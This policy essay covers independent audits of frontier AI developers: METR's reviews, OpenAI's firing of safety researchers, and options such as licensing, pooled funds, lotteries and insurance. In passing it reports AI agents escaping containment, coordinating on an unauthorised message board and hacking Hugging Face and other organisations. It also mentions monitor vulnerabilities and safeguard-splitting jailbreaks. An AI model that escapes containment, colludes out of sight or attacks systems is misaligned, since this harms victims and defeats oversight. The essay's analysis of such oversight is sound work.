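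McCandlish's second reason is serious, because an evaluator shouldn't publish a recipe for faster AI development to prove its independence. But Anthropic alone decided what counted as a recipe, while it was preparing to sell shares to the public. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that the company planned the sale for that same month. An opinion article in Financial Express sensibly proposes that an independent reviewer with security expertise decide what to withhold instead. The developer could still correct factual errors and argue for secrecy, but the reviewer would make the final decision.

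### The promises of autumn 2026

On 12 September 2026, Amodei published an essay calling for slower development of advanced AI and pledged to embed independent evaluators at Anthropic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the same day that his company would also expand outside evaluators' access, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

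Anthropic was the first to act, hiring Accenture's Faculty to test its safeguards and assess whether its models behave in line with human values. It said it would fund the work directly because the work was important and urgent, but that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources. In the same announcement, it conceded that there was "no settled system for funding independent evaluation" and that nobody had yet set standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report.

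Anthropic was also discussing pilots with METR and other nonprofits, which would cover their own costs and test "elements" of embedded evaluation. It had separately agreed to an eight-week METR investigation of four incidents in which its models hacked into other organisations' systems. Blaze Media reports that Anthropic left open the possibility of METR taking as much time as METR thought necessary. This matters because METR and Redwood had needed three times as many days at OpenAI as they had planned for the Hugging Face investigation.

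OpenAI took longer to name a partner. On 9 October it said it was "actively finalizing contracts with third-party safety assessors" and would announce details in the coming weeks. At that point, Accenture's was the only embedded contract that either company had announced. McCandlish said METR's big November report on Anthropic was separate from the September pledges and had begun well before them.

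A project at OpenAI came closer to what the companies had described. On 22 October METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood stress-tested OpenAI's system for detecting misbehaviour by its agents. They found several new vulnerabilities. Three weeks is long enough to find flaws in a system, but too short to see how a company behaves when a release is late and a test result is awkward, which is when an embedded evaluator would be most useful.

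Anthropic's Dario Amodei had argued that evaluators should be able to publish key findings without editorial control by developers, and OpenAI had called for editorial independence. Yet Reuters reported that both companies sought strict editorial control for themselves in the October contract talks, an account both disputed at least in part. In September, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators had signed a letter asking developers to use evaluators with full editorial control, and to give several evaluation groups the same access as the company's own safety staff.

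A promise of editorial independence still leaves open what a developer can redact. A developer can leave every conclusion in an evaluator's report unchanged but remove the evidence for them, as Anthropic did in November. Readers then have to take the conclusions on trust. To protect independence properly, a contract would need separate terms for conclusions and evidence, and a way to appeal against redactions.

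### The Hugging Face investigation

OpenAI brought in METR and Redwood in August 2026, after agents running on its models escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face. METR sent two employees and a contractor and took no payment from OpenAI. It found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

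These findings embarrassed OpenAI, which is good evidence that a developer's cooperation does not guarantee a favourable report. METR's refusal of payment probably helped, because OpenAI had no invoice to dispute and no follow-on contract to offer as an incentive. METR's donors covered the cost of the work, even though OpenAI is worth many times more than all of them could give. An evaluator without such donors could not have accepted the same terms.

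We learn less from the investigation about how much evaluators can find when a developer doesn't want them to look. Hugging Face already knew that someone had attacked it, and OpenAI needed a credible outside account of what had gone wrong. A developer that discovers a problem before anyone else has less to gain from inviting investigators. OpenAI also chose the two organisations, supplied the records and redacted the report, so nobody outside could check how much the missing details mattered.

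### METR's October review of Anthropic

On 20 October METR published a review of part of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic had claimed that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment (pursuing goals that people did not intend). METR's best guess was that this was correct, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if one arose.

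This is the clearest sign that METR can criticise a company it depends on for access. METR criticised the reasoning even though it agreed with the answer, and a reviewer anxious to please would have had little reason to do that. METR was also in the last days of its research for the November report and would need Anthropic's permission for any later work of that kind.

A sceptic could reply that METR still reached the verdict Anthropic wanted. Most readers will care more about "the risk is low" than about several pages of doubts about method. The public can't easily test that verdict, because METR had seen examples that do not appear in the published version. Those examples made METR think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, and readers learned this only because METR was free to tell them.

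The review also does not prove that criticism has no consequences, because Anthropic granted the access for the November report in August, before METR criticised the company in October. The access METR gets in 2027 will be a better test. Some earlier evidence is encouraging, since Anthropic granted the August access only three months after a previous review. In May, METR (2026) published its original assessment of another section of an Anthropic risk report alongside an updated version that reflected changes Anthropic was expected to make, with an appendix explaining the differences. Other evaluators should copy this practice, because it lets readers see whether a review became milder after the developer read it, and why.

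### OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers

Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three employees who worked on safety: Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack.

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR in that investigation. He wrote that OpenAI told him in person that it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "Talking to METR was my job", he said. He believed the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor how its agents reason. *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026) reproduces his account. Balesni said OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked the company's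 intellectual property, which he denied.

OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, from the newsletter thezvi, quotes a statement to the Wall Street Journal in which the company said an investigation had confirmed that they mishandled such information "outside established company procedures". OpenAI added that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation, and that it had not fired anyone for raising safety concerns. The three had written to OpenAI's safety leadership, urging the company to keep working with outside researchers. OpenAI replied that it agreed with their recommendations and remained committed to outside evaluators.

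Neither side has given outsiders enough evidence to choose between these accounts, and both could be partly true. Helping an investigator means sharing confidential information, so an employee who does it every day could easily share more than the company had authorised. A company could also use a real but minor breach as an excuse to remove people it found troublesome.

The dismissals could make evaluators less effective, whatever the reason for them. METR and Redwood received fuller records from OpenAI only after they noticed gaps in the first set, and a helpful employee can point out gaps that an outsider would miss. Balesni says that former colleagues are now afraid to speak and worry that OpenAI will search their personal phones for messages to outside groups. If that fear is widespread, evaluators will learn less from OpenAI's staff even if the evaluators' contracts with the company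 stay the same, and rules on fees or shareholdings would not prevent this.

The dismissals do not show that METR or Redwood behaved improperly, or that OpenAI has stopped working with them. Balesni feared that OpenAI would use the episode as a reason to stop working with METR. METR published its joint test of OpenAI's monitoring two weeks later, which is mildly reassuring, although much of that work may predate the dismissals.

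Clearer contracts could prevent some of these disputes. Before an evaluation starts, the developer and the evaluator could agree in writing which employees may talk to the evaluator and what they may share. The contract could also require the developer to describe any suspected breach in writing and let someone outside the employee's chain of command review it. OpenAI could then better protect its secrets, and employees in Korbak's position would know the limits of their role.

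## Should someone other than the developer choose and pay the auditor?

A developer that chooses and pays its auditor can reward leniency without breaking any rule on fees. A common fund, a regulator, an insurer or a public agency could choose the auditor, pay it, or do both. Each of these arrangements would weaken the auditor's reason to please the developer, but the auditor might then want to please whoever chooses or pays it instead.

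In a hypothetical case, an auditor discovers a week before a release that users can get around a model's safeguards against helping to make biological weapons by splitting a request into several innocent-looking questions. The developer's own safety framework forbids a release until those safeguards work, and fixing them would take a month. Arrangements for choosing and paying the auditor differ in who can dismiss the auditor, who can withhold its fee, and who learns of the flaw before the release.

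### The case for developer payment

The company that creates a risk should pay to have it checked. Frontier developers raise tens of billions of dollars for computing power, so taxpayers and charities have little reason to pay for their audits.

Developers can also act quickly. A company and an evaluator can sign a contract within weeks, while a common fund needs a board, staff and rules, and a public programme may need a new law. Anthropic cited urgency as a reason for paying Accenture directly this autumn.

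Competition for developers' business may also improve methods. An evaluator that found a faster way to test safeguards would win clients, and its rivals would copy it. King, a researcher at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, supports the FRONTIER Act partly because it would license verifiers instead of writing technical standards into law, where they would soon be outdated. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes licensed verifiers and takes no donations from AI developers, also expects competing organisations to improve their methods.

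The argument about cost is sound, but developers need not pay auditors directly, because a government could charge them a levy. Speed matters more now than it will in 2028, when the Illinois audits begin. Competition will improve auditing methods if developers hire the auditors who find the most problems, but it will make auditors more accommodating if developers hire those who cause the least trouble.

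In the invented case, an auditor working under the Illinois act would tell the developer about the flaw. The developer could still release the model on schedule and would risk a penalty for breaking its own framework only after the release. Officials might not see the report until 30 days after the developer received it.

### Shopping for a lenient auditor

Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, predicts a "race to the bottom" in Illinois. Because developers pay, he expects auditors to compete to give them the least trouble. Eventually, only the possibility of a lawsuit after someone was harmed would discourage a developer from hiring a rubber-stamp auditor. Bullock thinks the Illinois clauses are well designed, but doubts that a state government can run a complex technical programme for companies based elsewhere. He wants a federal agency to license auditors and write detailed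 rules for them.

Scholl, in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, doubts that licensing would be enough. The credit rating agencies had government approval before the 2008 crisis but still gave in to ratings shopping. An agency that refused would have lost market share immediately, while the penalties for lax ratings came years later and never threatened the agencies' survival. Scholl also points to the collapsed cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose accountants were fined only $745,000.

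Customers often keep paid inspectors honest in other industries. Manufacturers pay Underwriters Laboratories (UL) to test electrical products, and Weil explains in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026) that this works because the buyers are usually the people a faulty product would hurt. They want a strict test, so manufacturers want one too. But an AI model can help someone attack a company that has never used it. Scholl suspects that some AI customers would even prefer a model with a lenient verifier, because they would take it as a sign that the developer had focused on useful features.

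### Can the threat of losing a licence prevent shopping?

Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, developed the main theory behind licensed verifiers, which she calls regulatory markets. Under this system, a government sets the outcomes it wants, such as an acceptable level of risk, and licenses private regulators to achieve them. The private regulators write the detailed rules and compete for developers, who must hire one. If a regulator's clients turn out to be unsafe, the government can revoke its licence. In *Private Governance*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Hadfield and Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, present a related proposal in which developers that pass also get some protection from lawsuits. They hope it would produce a "race to the top".

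Hadfield's version gives the private regulator more power than Fathom's. Scholl says that Hadfield and Jack Clark of Anthropic would let the regulator impose meaningful penalties on a developer. Under Fathom's proposal, an IVO's main sanction is to refuse certification, and the IVO could lose the client by doing so. An IVO that can fine a developer and keep the contract has less reason to overlook a moderate problem.

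The threat of revocation can be powerful because an IVO that loses its licence loses all its clients, not just one. In an earlier example, a lenient report was worth $1.6 million in expected renewal income. Suppose the licence is worth $20 million in future income. The expected loss from revocation then exceeds the reward for leniency only if a lenient report raises the chance of revocation by more than 8 percentage points. A regulator that always recognised leniency would need to re-examine about one report in 12, or about one in six if it recognised leniency only half the time.

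Weil doubts that governments could do this. A regulator would need enough expertise to second-guess technical judgments and enough independence to resist powerful companies. A regulator with both, he argues, would have much less reason to outsource audits. This is the best objection to licensing, but it is slightly overstated, because re-examining a sample of audits takes fewer specialists than doing them all. In *Send Them In*, a September 2026 essay on AI policy, Leicht also considers evaluators somewhat easier to oversee than the training of frontier models.

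A regulator might catch a lenient IVO and still hesitate to revoke its licence. Scholl notes that governments have deliberately avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few remain. An AI regulator could face the same problem if revoking one licence would leave two developers without an IVO. A regulator that waits for proof of harm may also act too late, because years can pass without a catastrophe even when audits are poor.

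Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* argues that verification should be compulsory for catastrophic risks, but accepts that a competitive marketplace suits voluntary verification better. It also criticises OpenAI's proposal to let developers hire their own auditors without a licensing system. The FRONTIER Act would combine compulsory verification with a competitive market, a combination Fathom considers less natural.

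### The flaw under the FRONTIER Act

Under the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, a licensed IVO would have to tell the government about the flaw. If it had approved the safeguards in an earlier report, it would have seven days to send a supplemental report, and that deadline could fall on the day of the release. The developer would then have another seven days to explain how it would fix the problem.

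The shorter 72-hour deadline for alerting the Secretary of Commerce would apply only if the IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The Secretary could then suspend the release, and the Attorney General could ask a court to enforce the developer's own framework, which forbids the release.

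The bill has no clause on dismissing an IVO. A developer that dismissed one would need a replacement or face daily penalties, but it is unclear whether the dismissed IVO would still have to file a supplemental report due after its dismissal. The Under Secretary's rules should require it to.

Licensing also gives IVOs a new incentive to recommend every precaution they can think of, useful or not, because an IVO could keep its licence after a failure if the developer had ignored its advice. A developer given a long list of recommendations might miss the important ones.

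### Pooled funding

Koivula and Tlaie want frontier developers to pay into a common AI Assessment Fund. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, would bring the founding members together and provide the initial funding, and philanthropists could contribute more. An independent nonprofit would run the fund with advice from industry and civil society.

Koivula and Tlaie suggest that each company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. When they wrote in 2025, the largest companies were spending between $19 billion and $100 billion, so each would owe roughly $10 million to $50 million, about what a large American listed company pays for its financial audit. If six developers each paid $30 million, the fund would have $180 million. That would pay for 180 compliance audits at the $1 million price worked out earlier, so a fund of this size could also afford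 long and difficult tests of models.

Capital spending is an awkward basis for the charge, because a developer that rents computing power may have far less of it than one that builds data centres to get the same capacity. The FRONTIER Act's measure of AI spending would be fairer, because it counts money spent on developing AI whether or not it is recorded as capital spending. At the same rate, a company at the bill's threshold for very large developers, $10 billion over three years, would owe about $1.7 million a year.

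The fund would choose the auditors as well as pay them. This matters because the researchers behind the Gujarat experiment doubted that central payment would achieve much if companies still chose their auditors. The fund would require auditors to have a record of red-teaming (trying to make a model misbehave) and good internal security. It would also approve a set of methods and rotate auditors after a fixed period. Anthropic's June framework also suggests pooled funding, but doesn't specify that the fund would choose the auditors.

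A pooled fund removes an auditor's fear of losing one developer's fees, but an auditor that displeased the fund could lose nearly all its frontier work at once. Developers could exploit this if they controlled the fund's board or could threaten to stop contributing. Limiting developers to a minority of seats would reduce their control, and a compulsory levy would remove the threat to stop contributing. Fund managers might also favour familiar evaluators over a newcomer with a better method.

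Koivula and Tlaie acknowledge that a shared fund can raise antitrust concerns, since its contributors are competitors. An independent manager reduces that problem. They also accept that money alone won't protect auditors, and propose a protected channel for reporting interference, with sanctions for companies that retaliate.

In the hypothetical case, the developer could not dismiss the auditor or stop its fee. It could still make further testing difficult by cutting off access. The fund would also need a rule on whether to tell the government about the flaw.

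### Government ratings

Anthropic's June framework describes "evaluator shopping" as a risk and suggests that government agencies rate evaluators by criteria set in advance, such as the rigour of their public reasoning. A developer that hired a low-rated auditor would then face questions about that choice.

Auditors' public reasoning is an imperfect measure of their work because developers partly control what auditors publish. In November, Anthropic redacted much of METR's best evidence, which left readers with less reasoning to judge through no fault of METR's. Raters should therefore read the unredacted reports. *The case for mandatory pre-deployment safety audits*, a forum post, proposes comparing each auditor's performance with that of rival auditors and government safety institutes. An agency could also give every auditor the same test model with ten known flaws and count how many each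 finds.

Ratings discourage leniency, but they also encourage auditors to work towards whatever the agency measures. If it measures agreement with other auditors, an auditor that is the only one to find a real flaw may look unreliable. Weil's doubt about government expertise also applies here, because the agency would have to be able to judge audits in order to rate auditors.

Ratings alone would not stop a developer from dismissing the auditor in the invented case. They also might not stop the developer from choosing the lowest-rated auditor, so the law would also need to set a minimum rating for important audits.

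### Assignment by a regulator or by lot

Anthropic suggested that agencies could randomly assign highly rated evaluators to developers, particularly in high-stakes cases. In practice, a regulator would keep a list of qualified auditors, remove those with a conflict of interest or without the right expertise, and draw at random from the rest well before a release. The developer could object only by pointing to a conflict the regulator had missed.

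If four auditors remain in the lottery, each has a 25% chance of winning the next audit, whether its last report was harsh or favorable. In the earlier renewal example, a favorable report raised an auditor's chance of keeping the client from 50% to 90%. The lottery removes that difference, though an auditor might still hope for a consulting contract or a job from the developer.

Scholl objects that randomisation also destroys the competition that is supposed to improve auditors' methods. An auditor that invests in a better test gets no more work than one that does the minimum. The lottery could instead give better auditors more tickets. If the highest-rated of four auditors had four tickets, the second three, the third two and the last one, their chances would be 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. Auditors would then compete to impress the agency that rates them, which is an improvement only if the ratings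 are good.

A regulator could also choose each auditor itself. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues conclude in *Public vs Private Bodies* that auditors appointed by a public body have a reason to do good work, because they want to be appointed again. But public tendering is less flexible, and public appointment does not remove other conflicts, such as when an auditor also consults for the company it audits.

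If officials picked each auditor by hand, they could punish a developer they disliked by sending it the harshest auditor every year, or protect one they favoured. Anthropic has reason to worry about this after being forced to suspend models in June. A lottery leaves much less room for favouritism, provided officials can't manipulate the list of auditors.

In the invented case, only the regulator could replace an assigned auditor. If the developer still paid the auditor directly, it could delay payment, so random assignment works better when the fee comes from a fund or an escrow account. Assignment alone would not oblige the auditor to report the flaw to the regulator, so the law would also have to require that.

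### What Anthropic's October draft left out

Anthropic's October draft bill protects against auditor shopping much less than its June framework suggested. In CNA's account, the only such protections are the registration of evaluators and the ban on contingent fees. An Anthropic spokesperson said the draft represented the proposals in the June framework.

In posts collected by the newsletter thezvi, Bullock called it "kind of wild" that the draft had no government licensing for auditors. He considers licensing the minimum needed to prevent a race to the bottom, and asked whether Anthropic would trust OpenAI to pick a good auditor. He also found that the draft improves on the FRONTIER Act by specifying that auditors work on a continuing basis and giving them better access to information. Continuing access makes it harder for a developer to keep an awkward result from its auditor, but a developer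 that picks a lenient auditor benefits from that leniency all year.

Anthropic identified evaluator shopping as a risk in June, so it should have put a stronger remedy than registration into the bill it wrote four months later. Officials can learn from registration who the auditors are, but not whether they are any good. Anthropic did not break a promise by leaving out licensing, because the June framework listed it only as a possibility, along with ratings, pooled funds and random assignment.

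The draft's reporting deadline would also start later than the FRONTIER Act's. As CNA describes the draft, an evaluator that found an imminent risk would have 72 hours after completing its assessment to tell the Commerce Department. Under the FRONTIER Act, the 72 hours would start when the IVO determined that the risk existed. In the invented case, if the evaluator found the flaw halfway through a six-week assessment, the model could be on sale before the draft's 72 hours began. A developer could lengthen the delay by handing over documents slowly.

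### Insurers that commission the audit

Weil would require frontier developers to carry liability insurance. The government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay claims. Each insurer would assess the developer's risks itself or hire an evaluator to do it, then set a premium that reflected the findings. It could also make cover conditional on the developer fixing safety problems.

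If an insurer hires the auditor, the auditor's incentives change because its client loses money when an audit is too lenient. Suppose a policy covers $5 billion of harm and the true chance of a full claim is 1% a year, so the expected loss is $50 million a year. If a lenient audit persuades the insurer that the chance is only 0.2%, it might charge $10 million a year and lose an average of $40 million. The insurer would then have good reason to hire a stricter auditor.

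UL began in a similar way. Fire insurers backed its predecessor in 1894 because they had to pay when faulty wiring burned down buildings. American car insurers now fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which rates cars on, among other things, how well they avoid hitting pedestrians.

Each of Weil's policies would cover all of a developer's operations for one year. A new frontier training run, a decision to publish a model's weights, or capabilities beyond those already assessed would trigger a new review. Developers whose systems were hard to evaluate would pay more, which would give them a reason to be open with the auditor.

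Trout (2024) proposes a version in which the government provides the insurance. Developers above a computing threshold would have to join and pay a fee for each training run. The fee would rise with "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. Developers could not shop around for an insurer, but the fee would reward safety work only if it also depended on an assessment of their safeguards.

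An insurer that covers several developers might also pay for research that none of them would fund alone. A post from the Institute for Law & AI compares this to fire insurance. Making one house fire-resistant also protects its neighbours, and an insurer that covers the whole street gets most of the benefit. The author works for an AI insurance company and has a commercial interest in the idea, but the reasoning is sound where several developers share a risk.

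The insurance model is weakest for the largest disasters. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance each year of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but an insurer that has promised to pay at most $5 billion expects to lose only $5 million, so its premium would reflect 0.5% of that harm. Weil accepts this, and notes that COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. He would therefore keep public oversight of the extreme risks, require insurers to disclose their risk assessments, and hold them liable for false ones. He also suggests making all frontier developers share the cost of a catastrophe that one of them causes, as American nuclear operators do after a reactor accident.

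Many precautions reduce both moderate and extreme risks. Weil's example is containing AI agents during tests, which could prevent an expensive hack as well as something much worse. But the flaw in the invented case mainly concerns biological weapons, so an insurer might care more about a less dangerous flaw that was likely to lead to ordinary claims.

Critics also doubt that insurers can judge AI risk. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that insurers can't see which models their customers use or whether the promised controls exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and insurers never developed a good way to verify their customers' security. This problem may be smaller with only a handful of frontier developers, because an insurer could refuse to cover any developer that denied access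 to the insurer's auditor.

Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* quotes a report by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, which concluded that current AI evaluations were not designed for underwriting and are unfit for it. These evaluations measure how a model performs in a controlled test, whereas losses happen in use. Weil replies that insurers covered satellites and nuclear reactors before there was a record of losses, and can charge more when they are unsure. So insurers could set a price, but one based mostly on uncertainty gives a developer little guidance on what to fix.

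The same Insurance Thought Leadership article argues that data are no longer independent when the insurer is also the evaluator. An insurer might exaggerate a risk to justify a higher premium, or play down a flaw after selling the policy. Hiring a separate evaluator would help, but that evaluator would still depend on the insurer for its next contract. Developers could also look for a lenient insurer, or set up their own, known as a captive. A captive's losses would fall on the developer's own group, so a mandate should exclude captives and require every insurer to hold enough capital to pay claims.

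In the hypothetical case, the insurer could refuse to cover the release until the developer fixed the safeguards. The developer could not dismiss the auditor or withhold its fee, but it could approach another insurer. A rule requiring insurers to share recent findings with any other insurer the developer approaches would make switching insurers harder.

### Evaluation by a public body

A government agency could do the evaluation itself. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a Department of Energy testing programme proposed by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal. The programme would cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers would have to take part before releasing a model, supply code, training data and model weights on request, and pay heavy daily fines if they refused. Some of the tests could be classified,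 which would suit tests related to biological weapons.

Stein and colleagues studied auditing in nine settings, including aviation, finance and nuclear cybersecurity. Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing where the risks were severe and uncertain, the information was sensitive and a few companies dominated the industry. The researchers recommend that public bodies be directly involved in safety-critical tests of AI models, especially those that need access to a model's internal workings. Private auditors could review governance and security under public supervision. The findings are evidence of what governments do, but the researchers did not measure whether the public regimes worked better.

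Public bodies might need hundreds of staff for this in a jurisdiction as large as the United States or the EU. Anthropic's June framework also favours building government capacity, which it says could eventually supplement or replace private evaluators.

A public evaluator has no fee or contract to lose. But ministers may press it to go easy on an investor or to be harsh on a company that has offended them, and its staff may hope to work for a developer later.

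Leicht's main objection is that the American government does not have enough people with the right skills, and that its departments are still fighting over who controls AI policy, so expertise built in one department could become useless if another won. He also expects developers' staff to talk more openly to evaluators they already know, and dislikes placing officials inside private companies. He would have the government require developers to give outside evaluators access and decide when to send them in.

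The familiarity that Leicht values also threatens independence. He concedes that evaluators can grow too close to developers, but argues that the problem is worse while developers decide whether to give them access. With a government mandate, evaluators could be less friendly without risking that access. His argument is persuasive about access, but evaluators would still need a source of income that the developer did not control.

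Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, the Department of Energy would know about the flaw in the invented case because its own programme had found it. The developer could not dismiss the testers or withhold a fee. However, the bill requires developers to comply with the testing programme before release, not to pass a safety test.

### Who controls the auditor in each case?

The table applies the invented case to each arrangement. It leaves out ratings because they would not change who employs the auditor.

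| Arrangement | Who can dismiss the auditor? | Who can withhold the fee? | Who must hear of the flaw before release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois audit | Developer | Developer, but not lawfully because of the finding | Nobody outside the developer |
| FRONTIER Act IVO | Probably the developer | Probably the developer, unless new rules forbid it | Secretary of Commerce, if the risk is imminent and 72 hours have passed; otherwise perhaps nobody until release day |
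| Anthropic's October draft | Probably the developer | Developer, but not lawfully because of the finding | Perhaps nobody, if the assessment is unfinished |
| Pooled fund | Fund | Fund | Depends on the fund's rules |
| Assignment by regulator or lot | Regulator | Whoever pays, which could still be the developer | Depends on the regulator's rules |
| Mandatory insurance | Insurer | Insurer | Insurer; others only if the law requires it |
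| Public body | Government | Nobody, because there is no fee | The public body |

Different bodies can choose and pay the auditor, so legislators can combine these arrangements. A levy on developers could fund the audits, while a regulator could pick auditors at random from a rated list and appoint them for several years. Developers would still pay for the audits, but none could use its fees to get a more lenient auditor. Public specialists could run the most sensitive tests and recheck a sample of the auditors' work. Insurance could give developers another reason to prevent moderate harms, but it is a poor main safeguard against a pandemic.

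A fund and a lottery would take time to set up. Until they exist, having developers pay for audits under a licensing system is better than having no audits, especially if the law also protects auditors from dismissal. Legislators could immediately improve every arrangement by requiring auditors to report a serious flaw to the regulator within 24 hours of finding it, even if the developer disagrees or has just dismissed them.

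## Can independence rules be met and enforced while qualified auditors are few?

A regulator can assign auditors by lottery or revoke a bad auditor's licence only if other auditors can do the work. Few people can audit frontier AI developers, and independence rules reduce the number further. Most people who know frontier models well enough to audit them have worked for a developer, hold its shares or may want a job there. Rumman Chowdhury, who founded the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, says in Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* that being a purely independent evaluator is "nearly impossible" in such an undeveloped field.

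### Independence and expertise

An auditor with no ties to a company may also know little about how it works. The accounting firm Prager Metis audited the cryptocurrency exchange FTX before FTX collapsed. According to Accounting Today's *Prager Metis to pay $1.95M for FTX audits, independence violations*, the SEC's complaint alleged that the partner in charge "fundamentally did not understand FTX" and that his team lacked the competence and experience for the job.

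A lack of expertise can weaken an audit more than a conflict of interest does, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a former employee of a developer would notice 80% of its serious weaknesses but leave a quarter of those out of her report because she hopes to return to the company. Her report would contain 60% of the weaknesses. An outsider who noticed only 30% and reported them all would report half as many. The former employee would have to leave out more than 62.5% of what she found for the outsider's report to be more informative.

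But she would probably leave out the weaknesses most likely to delay a release, which are often the ones the public most needs to know about. The best arrangement would use her knowledge to find problems and let someone without her ties decide what to report.

### How many auditors would the rules require?

Six is a reasonable minimum for the number of developers that need audits, since six companies signed the White House accord. The table shows the estimated staff needed to audit all six, if each person works 46 weeks a year. It uses the compliance audit costed earlier, which took six people ten weeks. The model tests cover the four dangers that Anthropic's chief executive wants outsiders to test for: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The team sizes are assumptions.

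| Work | Staff for each developer | Full-time people for six developers |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly compliance audit (Illinois, FRONTIER Act) | Six people for ten weeks | 8 |
| Continuing IVO assessment (FRONTIER Act) | Ten people all year | 60 |
| Model tests every 120 days (Massachusetts proposal) | Three people for four weeks on each of four dangers, three times a year | 19 |

The total is 87 people. If the compliance audits covered all 12 companies that had published safety frameworks by May 2025, they would require about eight more people.

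The supply is harder to estimate. The field has a few dozen organisations, and one of the faster-growing, Vals AI, has about 30 employees. If 36 organisations each had 30, they would employ 1,080 people. If a quarter of them work on catastrophic risks, and half of those have no disqualifying tie to the developer in question, 135 people remain, nearly all of whom already have other work. These fractions are guesses, and slightly lower ones would leave too few people for all three kinds of work.

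Illinois alone would need only a small part of this workforce, so its audits are feasible if developers spread them over the year. If all six audits took place in the same ten weeks, they would need 36 people and six lead auditors at once. The FRONTIER Act makes this overlap more likely because every company that already counted as a large developer would have the same deadline for hiring its first compliance auditor. Giving each developer a different deadline would be an easy improvement.

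Even if there are enough auditors overall, a developer may struggle to find the right specialists, and a buyer can't easily tell which newcomers are competent. Fathom found that large companies looking for an AI evaluator turn to a handful of well-known ones.

### Former employees and waivers

Brundage and colleagues would let a developer's recent employees work as subcontractors on narrow technical tasks. The 12-month cooling-off rule in California's AB 1405 would limit this option. For example, an engineer who had just left a developer could not audit the monitoring system she built there, though she may be best able to find its flaws. She could still brief the auditors on how it works, if the state did not count a briefing as performing the audit.

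The bill before the U.S. House of Representatives would let an IVO add expertise by subcontracting parts of an assessment to specialist organisations. The subcontractors would have to meet the same conflict-of-interest rules for their part of the work.

Illinois may have the opposite problem. Its ban on financial interests covers the "third party" that the developer retains, so an accounting firm with no stake in the developer could apparently hire a testing laboratory that the developer partly owns. The audit report would have to list conflicts of interest among the people involved, but the law does not clearly forbid the arrangement. The FRONTIER Act's yearly compliance audit has the same gap.

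A waiver could also let a named person work on a particular audit despite a tie, provided the auditor disclosed the tie. Neither AB 1405 nor the FRONTIER Act sets out a waiver procedure, although the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could create one for IVOs when defining a conflict of interest. Individual team members probably need no waiver in Illinois, because the state's act requires only that their conflicts be disclosed.

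Waivers can easily become routine. An agency that refuses one may leave a developer without an audit, so it will face the most pressure to grant waivers when auditors are scarcest. Each waiver should therefore expire after one audit, and lead auditors should not be eligible. The agency should also publish how many waivers it grants, which would show whether the shortage was easing.

### Teams of accountants and specialists

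*Frontier AI Auditing*, the proposal by Brundage and colleagues, also suggests that several organisations could share an audit as a consortium. An accounting firm could check records and controls while a specialist laboratory tested the models. Neither could easily do the whole job, according to Malackowski and Malackowski (2026) in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, because accounting firms have not yet built knowledge of frontier models into their methods and the laboratories have little experience of formal compliance audits.

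Malackowski and Malackowski founded an AI assurance company, so they would benefit from demand for such audits. They also overstate Illinois law when they write that it forbids evaluators from having research relationships with developers. The law forbids a financial interest, which a research partnership doesn't necessarily involve.

California and Illinois both allow audit teams whose members have different skills. California's AB 1405 requires auditors' staff to have the necessary skills "collectively", so no single person needs all of them. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), which replaced the bill's text in May, accepts experience of "employing or contracting with" technical experts.

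The danger is that the lead auditor signs a conclusion he can't judge. An accountant might have no basis for disagreeing if a specialist told him that a jailbreak (a way of getting round a model's safeguards) was a minor problem. FTX's auditors had a similar weakness, according to the SEC's complaint. A second specialist with no connection to the first could repeat a sample of the tests, though this would take up more of the few people available. Large firms may also have consulting contracts with the developer, so a mixed team can have the conflicts of interest of both organisations.

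### Later start dates

Illinois's delay until 2028 gives auditors time to hire and train. California's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to set its procedures for designating IVOs, and auditors need not register under AB 1405 until a year later. The first Illinois audits could therefore take place before California has checked any auditor.

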